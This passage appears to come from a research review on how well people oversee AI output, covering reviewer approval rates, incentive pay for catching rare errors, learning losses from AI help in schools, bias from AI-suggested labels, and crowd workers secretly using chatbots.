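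Expectations probably affect checking too. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), annotators missed more positive cases when these were rare and raised more false alarms when they were common. In one condition where 10% of cases were positive, the average annotator missed more than half of the positives. A careful person who has seen 200 harmless outputs in a row may read the next one properly and still want unusually strong evidence before calling it wrong.

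*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes an experiment in which 577 people worked with an AI that failed to draw the right diagram 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People used the AI less when they saw more errors. The researchers expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage use more than failures on hard ones, but found no significant difference. The experiment measured use of the AI, so it doesn't show how many errors people would catch when errors are rare.

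### Why approval rates hide careless reviewers

Approval rates become less informative as AI improves. Suppose a coding agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of which are dangerous. A careful reviewer refuses eight of the dangerous ones, a careless reviewer refuses one, and both approve everything else. The careless reviewer has let through nine dangerous requests and the careful one two, but their approval rates are 99.9% and 99.2%. A manager could easily attribute that difference to chance or to a different mix of requests.

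The 97% approval rate that Anthropic reports for Claude Code's commands is therefore compatible with very different levels of care. Users reject the agent's plans far more often, which fits the checking inequality. A plan is more likely than a routine command to differ from what the user wants, and catching a bad one early can save a lot of work. But plans and commands also differ in other ways, such as how easy they are to understand.

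Time per review has a similar weakness as a measure of care, since an experienced programmer may recognise a safe command in a second. Anthropic's test measured care more directly by planting a dangerous request, but each tester saw only one. The results therefore can't show whether every tester would catch about one danger in seven or one tester in seven would catch them all. To measure how much reviewers differ, a company would have to show each of them several planted errors.

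### Paying people to find rare errors

An employer could restore effort by paying for accuracy, but this becomes expensive as the AI improves. A worker who copies an AI that is right 99% of the time already earns 99% of any bonus for correct answers, so even perfect checking adds little to their pay. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that if pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least as fast as one divided by the AI's error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the pay needed.

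Yin and colleagues illustrate their argument with simple functions that also show why an employer might want a less accurate AI. A worker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which is the share of the AI's errors they catch. That effort costs them e²/2 dollars per case, so full effort costs 50 cents. If the worker earns a bonus for each correct answer, their best effort is the AI's error rate times the bonus, capped at 1. Suppose each missed error costs the employer $80.

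| AI's error rate | Bonus that secures full effort | Expected loss with no checking | Employer's cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $5 | $16 | Pay for checking: $5 |
| 10% | $10 | $8 | Accept the errors: $8 |
| 5% | $20 | $4 | Accept the errors: $4 |

This employer would rather have an AI that is wrong 20% of the time than one that is wrong 10% of the time, because the employer can afford checking only with the less accurate one. An AI that is wrong 5% of the time is better than either, so the employer prefers a less accurate AI only over part of the range of error rates.

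Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's summary of their work, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an employer may delay adopting advanced AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. More complicated pay schemes don't remove the problem if pay still depends only on the accuracy of ordinary work, as with bonuses based on spot checks or on agreement with other workers. Yin and colleagues prove that the cost still grows without limit under such schemes as errors become rarer, though it may grow more slowly. They propose planting AI errors and paying people for catching them.

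The same bonus also leads different people to check with different amounts of care. In the example, one worker finds checking twice as burdensome as a colleague does. With a $5 bonus, both catch every error when the AI is wrong 40% of the time. When it is wrong 20% of the time, the first worker makes half as much effort as the colleague and catches 50% of the errors, while the colleague still catches all of them. At a 10% error rate, they catch 25% and 50%. The gap again grows and then shrinks as the AI improves, even though these workers reduce their effort gradually.

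Some employers may stop paying for careful work. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) argue in *Toward a Bad Job Economy* that AI makes satisfactory work much easier but excellent work only a little easier, so employers must pay more to get people to aim for excellence. In their model, firms may replace well-paid jobs that demand high effort with badly paid ones that demand little, even when the better jobs would create more value overall.

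Checking takes less effort when people know where the AI is likely to fail. Neither of the two reviewers at the start of this section has a reason to check an AI that is wrong 4% of the time. But if all its errors fall within a recognisable tenth of the cases, it is wrong on 40% of those, and both reviewers will check them.

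## Whether AI help makes careful and careless learners drift apart

People who let an AI do their practice for them usually learn less, so AI help can leave careless learners less skilled than careful ones. Randomised trials show fairly clearly that AI help can make people perform worse when they later work alone, although in some trials they performed better. The evidence that careful and careless learners drift apart is weaker, because most of it compares people who chose how to use the AI. When researchers group learners by earlier ability instead, the gap sometimes grows and sometimes shrinks.

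### How care turns into skill

Most of the workplace experiments measured people while they had AI help. Education researchers often take the help away and test people again to see what they have learned. Their results bear on oversight because people have to learn how to check an AI's work. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about work in general, that learning still matters because AI makes mistakes and its users have to check its output.

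In the earlier two-rater example, the careful rater checks 90% of cases and the careless one 30%. When the AI is wrong, 60% of their checks find the mistake, so they catch 54% and 18% of its mistakes. Suppose that checking skill also depends on practice. After a year, the careful rater's success rate has risen to 70%, while the careless rater's has fallen to 50% because they practiced a third as much. They now catch 63% and 15% of the mistakes, so the gap has grown from 36 points to 48 even though both check as often as before.

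A student with a chatbot is in a similar position, since they can either work through a problem or copy the answer. Education studies mostly measure skill, but several also record signs of diligence, such as how often people give up on a problem or how long they spend on homework.

### Trials that took the AI away

The best-known trial took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students from about fifty classes practised maths in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some had only their textbooks and notes, while others had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of their paper, Bastani and colleagues report that students with GPT Base did 48% better in practice but, when they later worked without it, 17% worse than students who had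 never had it.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI help also makes people less willing to try. The 1,222 participants were Americans recruited online for three experiments. In the first, people worked through 15 fraction problems, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so a user could just type "answer?". It was then removed without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. The other two experiments used the same design, one with fractions and one with reading comprehension.

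People could skip any problem. Their pay didn't depend on results and wrong answers carried no penalty, so skipping is a fairly good sign that someone didn't want to try. However, a person with no idea how to begin might also skip.

| Last three problems | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI help | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
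| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass that test by copying. The exclusions removed 43 people without AI and only 6 with it, so the group without AI lost more of its weakest members. The second experiment avoided this problem by testing everyone before the AI appeared, and the loss shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was also smaller there and could be due to chance.

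Skipping problems reflects diligence more than skill, so in two of the three experiments, a short session with AI made people less diligent once the AI was gone. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, and that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do. But they tested people immediately after the session, so the effect may not have lasted until the next day.

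In all three experiments, later scores were more spread out among people who had used AI. Much of this difference arises because scores on a three-question test tend to spread out when the average falls below full marks, so it may not mean that learners drifted apart.

Shen and Tamkin ran a smaller trial with 52 software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), developers with AI help scored 17% lower on a later test taken without it, and they didn't finish the learning task significantly faster.

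In other trials, AI help improved learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. About half could use any AI tool they liked. Everyone then took a short test without AI. Access to AI raised the average score from 56.3% by 6.7 percentage points, or 0.27 standard deviations. A week later, the students who had used AI were still 5.1 points ahead on a new test. More of them had cheated on the first test, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most about a third of the initial gain.

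The students with AI spent as long on the task as those without it, about 33 minutes, but wrote less and read more. They had little else to do in the laboratory with any time they saved, whereas a student at home can stop studying. The trial therefore shows how AI affects half an hour of study, but not whether it changes how much people study, which is where diligence would matter most.

Contractor and Reyes also compared their results with 22 estimates from 13 other experiments. The average effect was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Losses often came from settings where the AI could do the practice for the learner, as in Turkey, and gains often came from settings where it acted more like a coach.

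### Asking for answers and asking for explanations

If AI harms learning mainly by doing people's practice for them, the harm should depend on what they ask it for. After the second fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the AI | Share of people with access | Solved later | Skipped later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
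| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| No access to AI | – | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for answers scored 11 points lower than people who asked for hints. But people chose how to use the assistant, so the two groups may have differed from the start. They had done about equally well on three easy problems beforehand, though that is weak evidence of how they would do on harder ones. A stronger sign of existing differences is that people who had the AI but ignored it scored 12 points higher than people who never had it. Neither of these groups used any AI help, so those who ignored it were probably better at fractions or keener to begin with.

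Liu and colleagues randomised access to the AI, so we can estimate roughly how much of the gap it caused. Overall, people with access scored 6 percentage points lower than people without it. If the AI made no difference to those who asked for hints or ignored it, the whole loss fell on the 61% who asked for answers, who must have lost about 10 points on average. The others solved about 80% of the later problems, 15 points more than the answer-seekers. On this assumption, the two groups would have been only about 5 points apart without AI. The harm from asking for answers was larger than 10 points if hints helped people learn, and smaller if hints also did harm.

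Contractor and Reyes used a language model to sort conversation logs, which are more reliable than people's own accounts. About 49% of AI users worked with the AI, mainly by asking it to explain concepts, while 32% had it do the work for them, often by drafting the essay. The table compares each group with students who had no AI, in standard deviations.

| | Essay written with AI | Essay a week later, without AI | Test the same day | Test a week later |
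|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked with the AI | +0.05 | +0.22 | +0.44 | +0.29 |
| Had the AI do the work | +0.54 | +0.02 | +0.33 | +0.19 |

Anyone who judged these students by their AI-assisted essays would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order. Students who had the AI do the work also spent about 8% less time on the task than those who worked with it, which is consistent with their being less diligent. Both groups seem to have learned something, though, and their test scores differ only slightly. All the results from a week later could be due to chance, and the comparison is again weakened because students chose how to use the AI.

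Shen and Tamkin's developers show a similar pattern. Those who delegated the work to the AI got the lowest scores on the later test.

The Turkish trial provides stronger evidence, because the researchers decided which students could get answers. A third group used GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of solutions. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that these students solved 127% more practice problems than students without AI and then did equally well on the test. Withholding answers therefore seems to have prevented the harm. But Knowledge at Wharton notes that GPT Tutor also included input from teachers, so the hints may not fully explain the result. The large gain in practice also didn't carry over to the test, which suggests that students relied on even good hints for some of their thinking.

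Getting answers rather than explanations is therefore part of the reason some people learn less from an AI assistant, at least in maths. Nobody has randomised which kind of person asks for answers. Careless learners probably ask for them more often, but none of these trials measured diligence beforehand to check.

### Thirty months of homework

The trials lasted hours or weeks, but Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China for up to 30 months. Hardly any of the students used AI at the start, and about 80% did by June 2025. An online platform recorded their homework scores and how long each assignment took. Strömberg and colleagues compared how students' results changed after they started using AI with how results changed over the same months among students who never used it.

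Six months after students started using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% of the pre-AI average, and the time they spent on each assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45. But their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Students who had used AI for at least two years scored 18% lower on the college entrance exam and 24% lower on the senior high school entrance exam.

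The losses fell mainly on students who rushed. Students without AI generally needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment. Among those who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished faster than that, and they got high homework scores but very low exam scores. Strömberg and colleagues don't calculate how much of the total loss these students account for. AI users who still spent 50 to 65 minutes got better homework scores than other students who took as long, and about the same exam scores. They had been roughly average students before they used AI, so earlier ability doesn't explain why they avoided the loss.

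Of all the education research, this comes closest to showing careful and careless learners drifting apart. Students who had done similarly well in exams ended up far apart, and the visible difference between them was how long they spent on their work. But students chose how long to spend, and the reasons for that choice may also have affected their exam results.

Strömberg and colleagues doubt that motivation explains which students rushed, because the students had similar exam scores beforehand. This isn't very convincing, since before AI a student who hated homework couldn't get a good mark in half an hour, and so had to put in the time and learned something. AI may have exposed existing differences in motivation, much as it seems to have exposed differences in persistence among illustrators.

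The size of the loss is also puzzling, because students saved only two to three hours a week on homework, or 5–6% of their total study time. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students who had AI do their main homework probably used it for smaller tasks too, and that people who skip the practice may also get less out of lessons. Some students may already have been losing interest in school when they turned to AI, but this can't explain much of the loss, since only five students without AI saw their exam scores drop by more than 20% of the average within six months. The loss also grew with use, from 5% among students who used AI for up to an hour a week to 30% among those who used it for five hours or more.

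The damage was hard for teachers to notice because homework scores improved. Among AI users with above-average homework scores, those with the best homework tended to do worst in exams. Approval rates can hide careless reviewers in a similar way. Students may not notice the damage either. Strömberg and colleagues point out that those in the Turkish trial didn't think they had learned less.

American data show a similar change in study habits without relying on students to report when they started using AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) examined 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, a maths learning platform. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems that require them to move things on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by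 26.9% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31.3% among high-school students and by 9% among middle-school students, and didn't detectably change among fifth-graders, who have less freedom to use AI unsupervised.

Rismanchian and colleagues then looked at a college placement test run on the same platform. When the test was supervised, students' odds of solving a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems, which would lower a 60% chance to about 53%. When it was unsupervised, the odds rose by 85%. AI is the most likely cause, because a change in the curriculum or the students is unlikely to have opposite effects depending on supervision.

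However, the study times and test results come from different groups of students, and the researchers couldn't see who used AI. So the data show that students as a whole put in less effort and learned less, but not whether those who cut their effort most also had the largest drop in learning.

### Whether stronger learners pull ahead

Several studies compare learners by their earlier performance. *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that AI help widened the gap between stronger and weaker learners. Its 132 participants worked on logic puzzles, using clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without access to an AI assistant, then alone again. Those with access could ask the assistant for help once per puzzle, for a small deduction from their score. The assistant was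 always right and revealed the positions of three objects to some people and one to others.

Wu and colleagues split participants into a stronger and a weaker half by their performance in the first stage. The table shows how many objects participants placed correctly per minute in the last stage, when nobody had AI.

| | Stronger half | Weaker half | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI earlier | 4.82 | 3.36 | 1.46 |
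| Assistant that revealed three positions | 5.19 | 2.63 | 2.56 |

About two-thirds of the extra gap comes from the weaker half doing worse than they would have without AI. But each figure is an average of only about 20 people. Wu and colleagues tested each gap separately but didn't test whether one was larger than the other, so the widening could be due to chance.

The way people used the assistant fits the idea that it replaced practice. The weaker half asked for help on 37% of puzzles, compared with 22% for the stronger half. They also spent a smaller share of their time thinking before they asked (81% compared with 91%). They did much worse than the stronger half but were slightly more confident that they had found a strategy, and people who wrongly believe they have mastered a task have little reason to keep practising it.

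Wu and colleagues also matched heavy users of the assistant with people who had started at a similar level and used no AI. In the last stage, heavy users put 4.15 of the six objects in the right place and took 116 seconds per puzzle, while their matches placed 4.99 correctly and took 78 seconds. Light users did at least as well as their matches. These comparisons again depend on how much help people chose to use, and someone who finds the puzzles hard to learn may ask for more.

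The more limited assistant, which revealed only one position, brought no clear benefit while people had it, and afterwards they did somewhat worse than people who had no AI. A weak hint can apparently interrupt someone's thinking without getting them much closer to the answer.

Contractor and Reyes also found signs of a widening gap. Among students in the bottom quarter by college grades, AI access raised scores on the first test by only 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.19 to 0.29 in the other three quarters. The pattern was similar when students were grouped by their scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test, except that the third quarter gained the most. Each quarter contained only about 50 students, so these figures are imprecise.

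Most of the overall gain was in the middle of the score range. Access to AI raised the share of students who scored at least 60% on the first test by about 10 percentage points, though this could be chance, and hardly changed the share who scored at least 80%. Students who would have learned almost nothing without AI probably still learned almost nothing with it. This counts against the idea that AI help lifts the least careful learners, although some students at the bottom may have been weak rather than careless.

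In a trial of 179 students at Texas A&M University, neither grades nor earlier knowledge of the subject significantly predicted who gained from ChatGPT. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, asked the students to teach themselves about language models for at least three hours a day over three days. Students who could use only ChatGPT scored 56% on average in the final exam, and those who could use anything except a chatbot scored 48%. However, 20 people dropped out of the group without a chatbot and 9 dropped out of the ChatGPT group, so the students who finished in each group may not have been comparable.

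The gains did depend on what Anand and Idan call "AI Interaction Competence", meaning the skills and habits needed to prompt a model well and to filter and verify its answers. This trait is especially relevant to oversight because verifying answers is most of an overseer's job. However, Anand and Idan describe its measurement inconsistently. They list it among the things students rated in themselves before the trial, but later write that they did not ask students to rate it and inferred it from behaviour instead. It is therefore unclear whether the result concerns skill, diligence or confidence with chatbots.

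Anand and Idan also randomised how much effort they asked for, which is rare in this field. They told some beginners with ChatGPT to study for four hours a day instead of three. This made no difference, with these students scoring 37% and the other beginners 38%. A third group of beginners got a map of the main concepts and a suggested order for studying them. They scored 45%, and their scores were less spread out. The map seemed to help most among students who were less competent at using AI, though the evidence for these benefits is borderline. Extra hours may do little for people who don't know how to use them, in which case people need some skill before diligence can help.

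In China, the gap narrowed as exam scores fell by 24% among students who had been in the top third before AI and by 16% among those in the bottom third. Students who had learned the most from their homework perhaps lost the most when they stopped doing it. Similarly, the two raters in the earlier case end up closer together because the careful one stops checking.

| Study | Stronger learners | Weaker learners | Gap in later tests |
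|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Slightly better with AI | Worse with AI | Wider |
| Contractor and Reyes | Better with AI | Little change | Wider |
| Anand and Idan | Better with AI | Better with AI | No clear change |
| Strömberg and colleagues | Much worse with AI | Worse with AI | Narrower |

The first three rows come from randomised trials, and the last from students who chose whether and when to start using AI. The trials are better evidence of cause and effect, but they lasted between an hour and about ten days, with a few dozen people in each group. The Chinese data cover thousands of students over years. Neither kind of study shows that AI generally makes strong learners pull ahead.

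Weaker learners can also catch up while they still have the AI. In a 2025 experiment, students wrote one essay with AI and one without, and the AI helped the less skilled writers more. The skilled writers showed no sign of using it in more sophisticated ways. AI has the same levelling effect in professional writing. This result concerns what students can produce with help, so it is weak evidence about what they learned. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, some students wrote better essays with AI but no better ones without it.

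### Conscientious students and AI use

Surveys come closer to measuring diligence, but they are worse at showing cause and effect. *Too much ChatGPT?* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study by Azeem and Abbas, who surveyed 326 business undergraduates in Pakistan at three points. Students who rated themselves as more conscientious used AI less for academic work. Students who used it more had slightly lower grades, less confidence in their academic abilities and a stronger sense that effort was pointless. Azeem and Abbas conclude that conscientious students do better partly because they use AI less.

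The same results could appear even if AI had no effect on grades. Suppose half of students are conscientious and average 80 in exams, while the other half average 70, with or without AI. If 30% of the conscientious students and 70% of the others are heavy users, then heavy users will average 73 and everyone else 77. Comparing these averages would wrongly suggest that heavy AI use lowers grades by four marks. Researchers can adjust for conscientiousness, but the adjustment is only as accurate as the short questionnaire used to measure it.

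The causation may also be reversed, because students who are already struggling have more reason to turn to a chatbot. Spreading the survey questions over time doesn't solve this. Students reported their grades last, but these were cumulative grades, partly earned before they answered the questions about AI.

Students may also be dishonest about using AI. Rismanchian and colleagues describe a study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied it. Students who want to seem conscientious on a questionnaire may also want to seem as if they don't need a chatbot, which would link the two answers regardless of what they actually do.

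In the Chinese data, students in the top third by earlier exam scores were slightly more likely to take up AI than those in the bottom third, and did so two to three months sooner. High scores aren't the same as conscientiousness, but this suggests that if careful students do use AI less in Pakistan, the pattern may be specific to that place and time.

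## Annotators who accept, correct or outsource labels

Annotators who start from an AI's suggested labels leave many of its errors uncorrected, though lack of knowledge and a favourable view of AI seem to explain this at least as well as carelessness. AI help also makes careless annotators harder to find, because people who accept every suggestion tend to agree with their colleagues, and those who secretly have a chatbot do the whole job may outscore annotators who do it themselves.

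### How pre-annotation works

In pre-annotation, the annotator sees each item with a label that a model has proposed. They accept the label if it looks right, usually with one click. Otherwise, they reject it and often have to supply a better one.

Annotators can make two kinds of mistake. Undercorrection means accepting a wrong label, and overcorrection means changing a right one.

Undercorrection rate = wrong labels accepted ÷ wrong labels suggested

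Overcorrection rate = right labels changed ÷ right labels suggested

Annotators can undercorrect only when the AI's label is wrong, and overcorrect only when it is right. Suppose a model labels 1,000 comments and gets 100 wrong. An annotator with an undercorrection rate of 40% and an overcorrection rate of 5% leaves 40 of the model's mistakes in place and adds 45 new ones, for a total of 85 wrong labels. A colleague who accepts every label without reading the comments ends up with 100. If the first annotator's overcorrection rate were 7%, they would end up with 103 wrong labels, more than the colleague who read nothing.

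Accepting a label takes less work than correcting it, so carelessness should mostly show up as undercorrection.

### An experiment with ten emissions tables

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, each with a suggested figure for a particular year and type of emission, and marked the figure as correct or incorrect.

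The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves to control the errors. The first three suggestions were all correct for some people and all wrong for others. Each person was scored on the remaining seven, of which four were wrong and three were correct. The researchers also randomised whether people who rejected a figure had to type the correct one, and whether the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus. At least a week earlier, a little under half of the participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation.

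| Comparison | Wrong figures accepted | Right figures rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to type a correction | More | Fewer | 68%, against 66% without |
| Sceptical of AI | Fewer | More | Higher |
| Spent more time (adjusted) | Fewer | More | Higher |
| Saw three wrong figures first | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Could earn a bonus | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

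People who had to type corrections rejected fewer figures. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones, which made them slightly more accurate overall. This advantage disappears in a statistical model that adjusts for participants' characteristics, so having to type corrections probably made little difference to accuracy. The abstract emphasizes the harm from fewer rejections and more accepted errors, but omits the accuracy result. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) rewrote the abstract for the journal version and again left that result out.

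Overcorrection must have fallen by more than undercorrection rose for accuracy to rise. If undercorrection rose by 2 percentage points, overcorrection would have had to fall by about 7 to raise accuracy by 2 points. One table may explain part of this. Its suggested figure for BlackBerry was right, but recognising this took knowledge of two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of people accepted it. Having to type a replacement may have made some of the others look again. It may also have just put them off making a correction, in which case they accepted the right figure to avoid the effort.

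Most AI systems in ordinary use are right more often than the one in this experiment. With fewer wrong suggestions, the extra step could raise overall accuracy by more while still letting a larger share of the AI's errors through. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of annotators judge the labels and another correct them, so that rejecting a label doesn't make more work for the person who rejects it.

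### Sceptical annotators and slow ones

Beck and colleagues found that attitudes to AI predicted accuracy better than age, sex or ethnicity did. People with more negative views of AI accepted fewer of its errors, and Shaw and Nave found something similar with puzzles. Unlike Shaw and Nave, Beck and colleagues measured attitudes before the task, so using the AI during the task can't have shaped those attitudes.

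But the mix of right and wrong figures favoured sceptics. Rejecting all seven figures without reading anything would have scored 57%, while accepting them all would have scored 43%. Suppose a sceptic's undercorrection rate is 10 points lower than a colleague's and their overcorrection rate is 5 points higher. The sceptic would be 3.6 points more accurate on these tables, but 3.5 points less accurate with an AI that is right 90% of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that sceptics catch more AI errors, but weak evidence that they produce better labels in ordinary work.

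Sceptics may check more thoroughly, or they may need less evidence to reject a figure. Their advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for time spent, so working more slowly doesn't fully explain it.

The experiment's closest measure of diligence is the time people spent. Total time barely correlated with accuracy (below 0.04). But when the researchers divided people into quarters by time and adjusted for other differences, slower people were more accurate and accepted fewer wrong figures, though they also rejected more right ones. Both results can hold if the fastest people do badly and some of the slowest have just left the page open. The adjusted result is more informative, but people chose how long to spend, so it doesn't show that slowing a hasty annotator down would help.

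People spent about as long on tables with a wrong suggestion (54 seconds on average) as on tables with a right one (55 seconds). They averaged 71 seconds per table on the first three tables and 48 on the rest, possibly because they were learning the task or paying less attention.

### Errors that need attention and errors that need knowledge

People caught some kinds of error much more often than others. They caught 82% of simple slips, such as a figure with two digits confused, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or type of emission, but only 31% of errors that broke the rules about which figures count.

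Noticing a wrong digit takes attention but no expertise, so the 18% of slips that people missed are probably the clearest sign of carelessness in the experiment. To catch errors that broke the rules, people also had to understand the rules. The rules were at the bottom of every screen, but even someone who read them carefully might have misapplied them, so lack of skill probably explains many of the missed errors of this kind. Comparing how each annotator did on the easy and hard errors would help to separate skill from diligence.

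The bonus may have failed for the same reason, since paying people more doesn't give them knowledge they lack. It was also small. Only the top tenth of participants got the extra £0.75 on top of £1.95, so it was worth 7.5 pence to the average participant. Careless participants had even less reason to expect to win it. Beck and colleagues suggest that many people were already trying their best.

Three wrong suggestions at the start didn't make people more careful later. Perhaps people already had firm opinions about AI, or judged each figure separately. Those who missed the early errors had no reason to change their opinion of the AI.

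The experiment has no group that worked without suggestions, so it can show which annotators missed more of the AI's errors, but not whether the AI widened or narrowed the gap between them.

### Suggestions that made annotators agree

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* describes an experiment in which some annotators worked without AI help, but the task had no clear right answers. Annotators read short excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination and chose which of 20 themes applied. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts. Those with AI help saw themes suggested by a language model, either listed below the text or already highlighted.

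People working alone took 54 seconds per excerpt, and people with GPT-4's suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds. Part of the increase may come from an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful.

When people worked alone, the majority agreed with only 40% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 81–87% when they saw its suggestions. For example, people working alone applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 excerpts, while people who saw the suggestions as a list applied it to 19. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference.

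These labels would also make the AI look better in a test. The F1 score, a common measure that runs from 0 to 1, combines how many of a model's labels are right with how many of the right labels it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the majority labels of annotators who worked unaided and 0.79 against those of annotators who had seen its suggestions. Some of the changed labels may be improvements, because the task is subjective, but a company can't find out how good a model is by comparing it with labels the model suggested.

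It is less clear that people became careless. The researchers hid two easy test questions among each person's excerpts, and people who saw suggestions failed them about as often as people who didn't. But questions this easy can't measure how hard anyone thought about a doubtful theme.

The suggestions made differences between annotators harder to see. All five annotators agreed with 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked alone and with 38% when the labels were already highlighted. People who all accept the same suggestion will agree even if it is wrong, so when managers treat agreement as a sign of quality, as they often do, an annotator who never reads the text can look as reliable as one who does.

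### Annotators who did save time

*AnnoABSA* (Hellwig, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller study in which AI suggestions cut the average annotation time per review by about 30%, from 34.8 seconds to 24.2. Eight computer science students and doctoral researchers with experience of this kind of work each labelled 50 restaurant reviews with an AI's suggestions and 50 without. In a sentence about delicious pizza, for example, they had to mark "pizza" as the subject and "delicious" as the opinion, then choose a category and a positive or negative rating.

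The difference between the two tasks may explain why only one group saved time. Accepting a good suggestion in the restaurant task saves an annotator several clicks and menu choices. People who labelled the New York conversations had little to mark by hand and extra text to read. The restaurant annotators were also experienced. All of them worked both with and without the AI, so differences between people are less likely to distort the comparison.

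Hellwig and colleagues measured speed but not the accuracy of the finished labels. The annotators may have saved time because the software reduced clicking, because they checked the labels less diligently, or both.

### How many people secretly use a chatbot

The first well-known estimate of secret AI use came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid 44 workers a dollar for each summary of a medical abstract. They trained a model to tell ChatGPT's summaries from human ones collected for an earlier study, then applied it to the 46 new summaries. Between 33% and 46% appeared to come from an AI, depending on how certain they required the model to be. The model correctly classed as human all five new summaries that contained no pasted text. But with so few summaries, the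 true share could easily be anywhere from a fifth to three-fifths.

A larger follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated the share at around 30% for a similar task.

More recent estimates vary widely by platform. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, asked 250 people about drones and privacy and recorded what they typed and pasted. They suspected under 10% of participants on Prolific of using a language model for their written answers, but more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports a similar figure for Prolific. The study compared the keystrokes of 928 people with their final answers in mid-2025 and found that about 9% had submitted text they couldn't have typed themselves.

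The Prolific figures of 30% and 9% come from different tasks, so they aren't good evidence of a fall. Summarising a medical abstract is tedious work that a chatbot does well, while a survey asks people for their own opinions. The method of detection also affects the figures. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a pilot on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. That figure is best read as an upper limit on chatbot use, because people also copy text for innocent reasons, such as drafting an answer in another program.

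AI agents that complete whole surveys on their own seem to be much rarer. Bradley, the chief executive of Prolific, reports that a company study of 5,200 participants on ten platforms detected agents in at most 1% of cases outside Mechanical Turk. Prolific has a commercial interest in that result, but Xu and Malkin found no agents among their participants.

Nearly all these estimates concern written answers, so nobody knows how many annotators who only choose labels ask a chatbot first. But the problem probably affects people who judge AI output. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, 58 of the 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers had done so to evaluate a model's output. Of the 44 who had noticed AI-written answers, six had kept at least some of them in their data without special treatment.

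### Why outsourced work passes quality checks

Most quality checks are designed to catch people who answer badly, so they can miss annotators who use a chatbot, which usually answers well. According to Prolific's *How do I prevent AI generated responses in my study?*, AI passes about 99.8% of standard attention checks. Gold items have the same weakness unless managers build them from cases that the AI gets wrong.

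A worker's approval record doesn't help much in detecting chatbot use. Xu and Malkin accepted only people whose earlier clients had approved more than 98% of their work, yet they suspected most of those on Mechanical Turk of using chatbots. Checking for agreement between workers may favour chatbot users, because their answers tend to be similar. Unusually fast work is a better clue, and 28 of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI-written answers had relied on it, but workers can avoid detection this way by waiting a few minutes before submitting.

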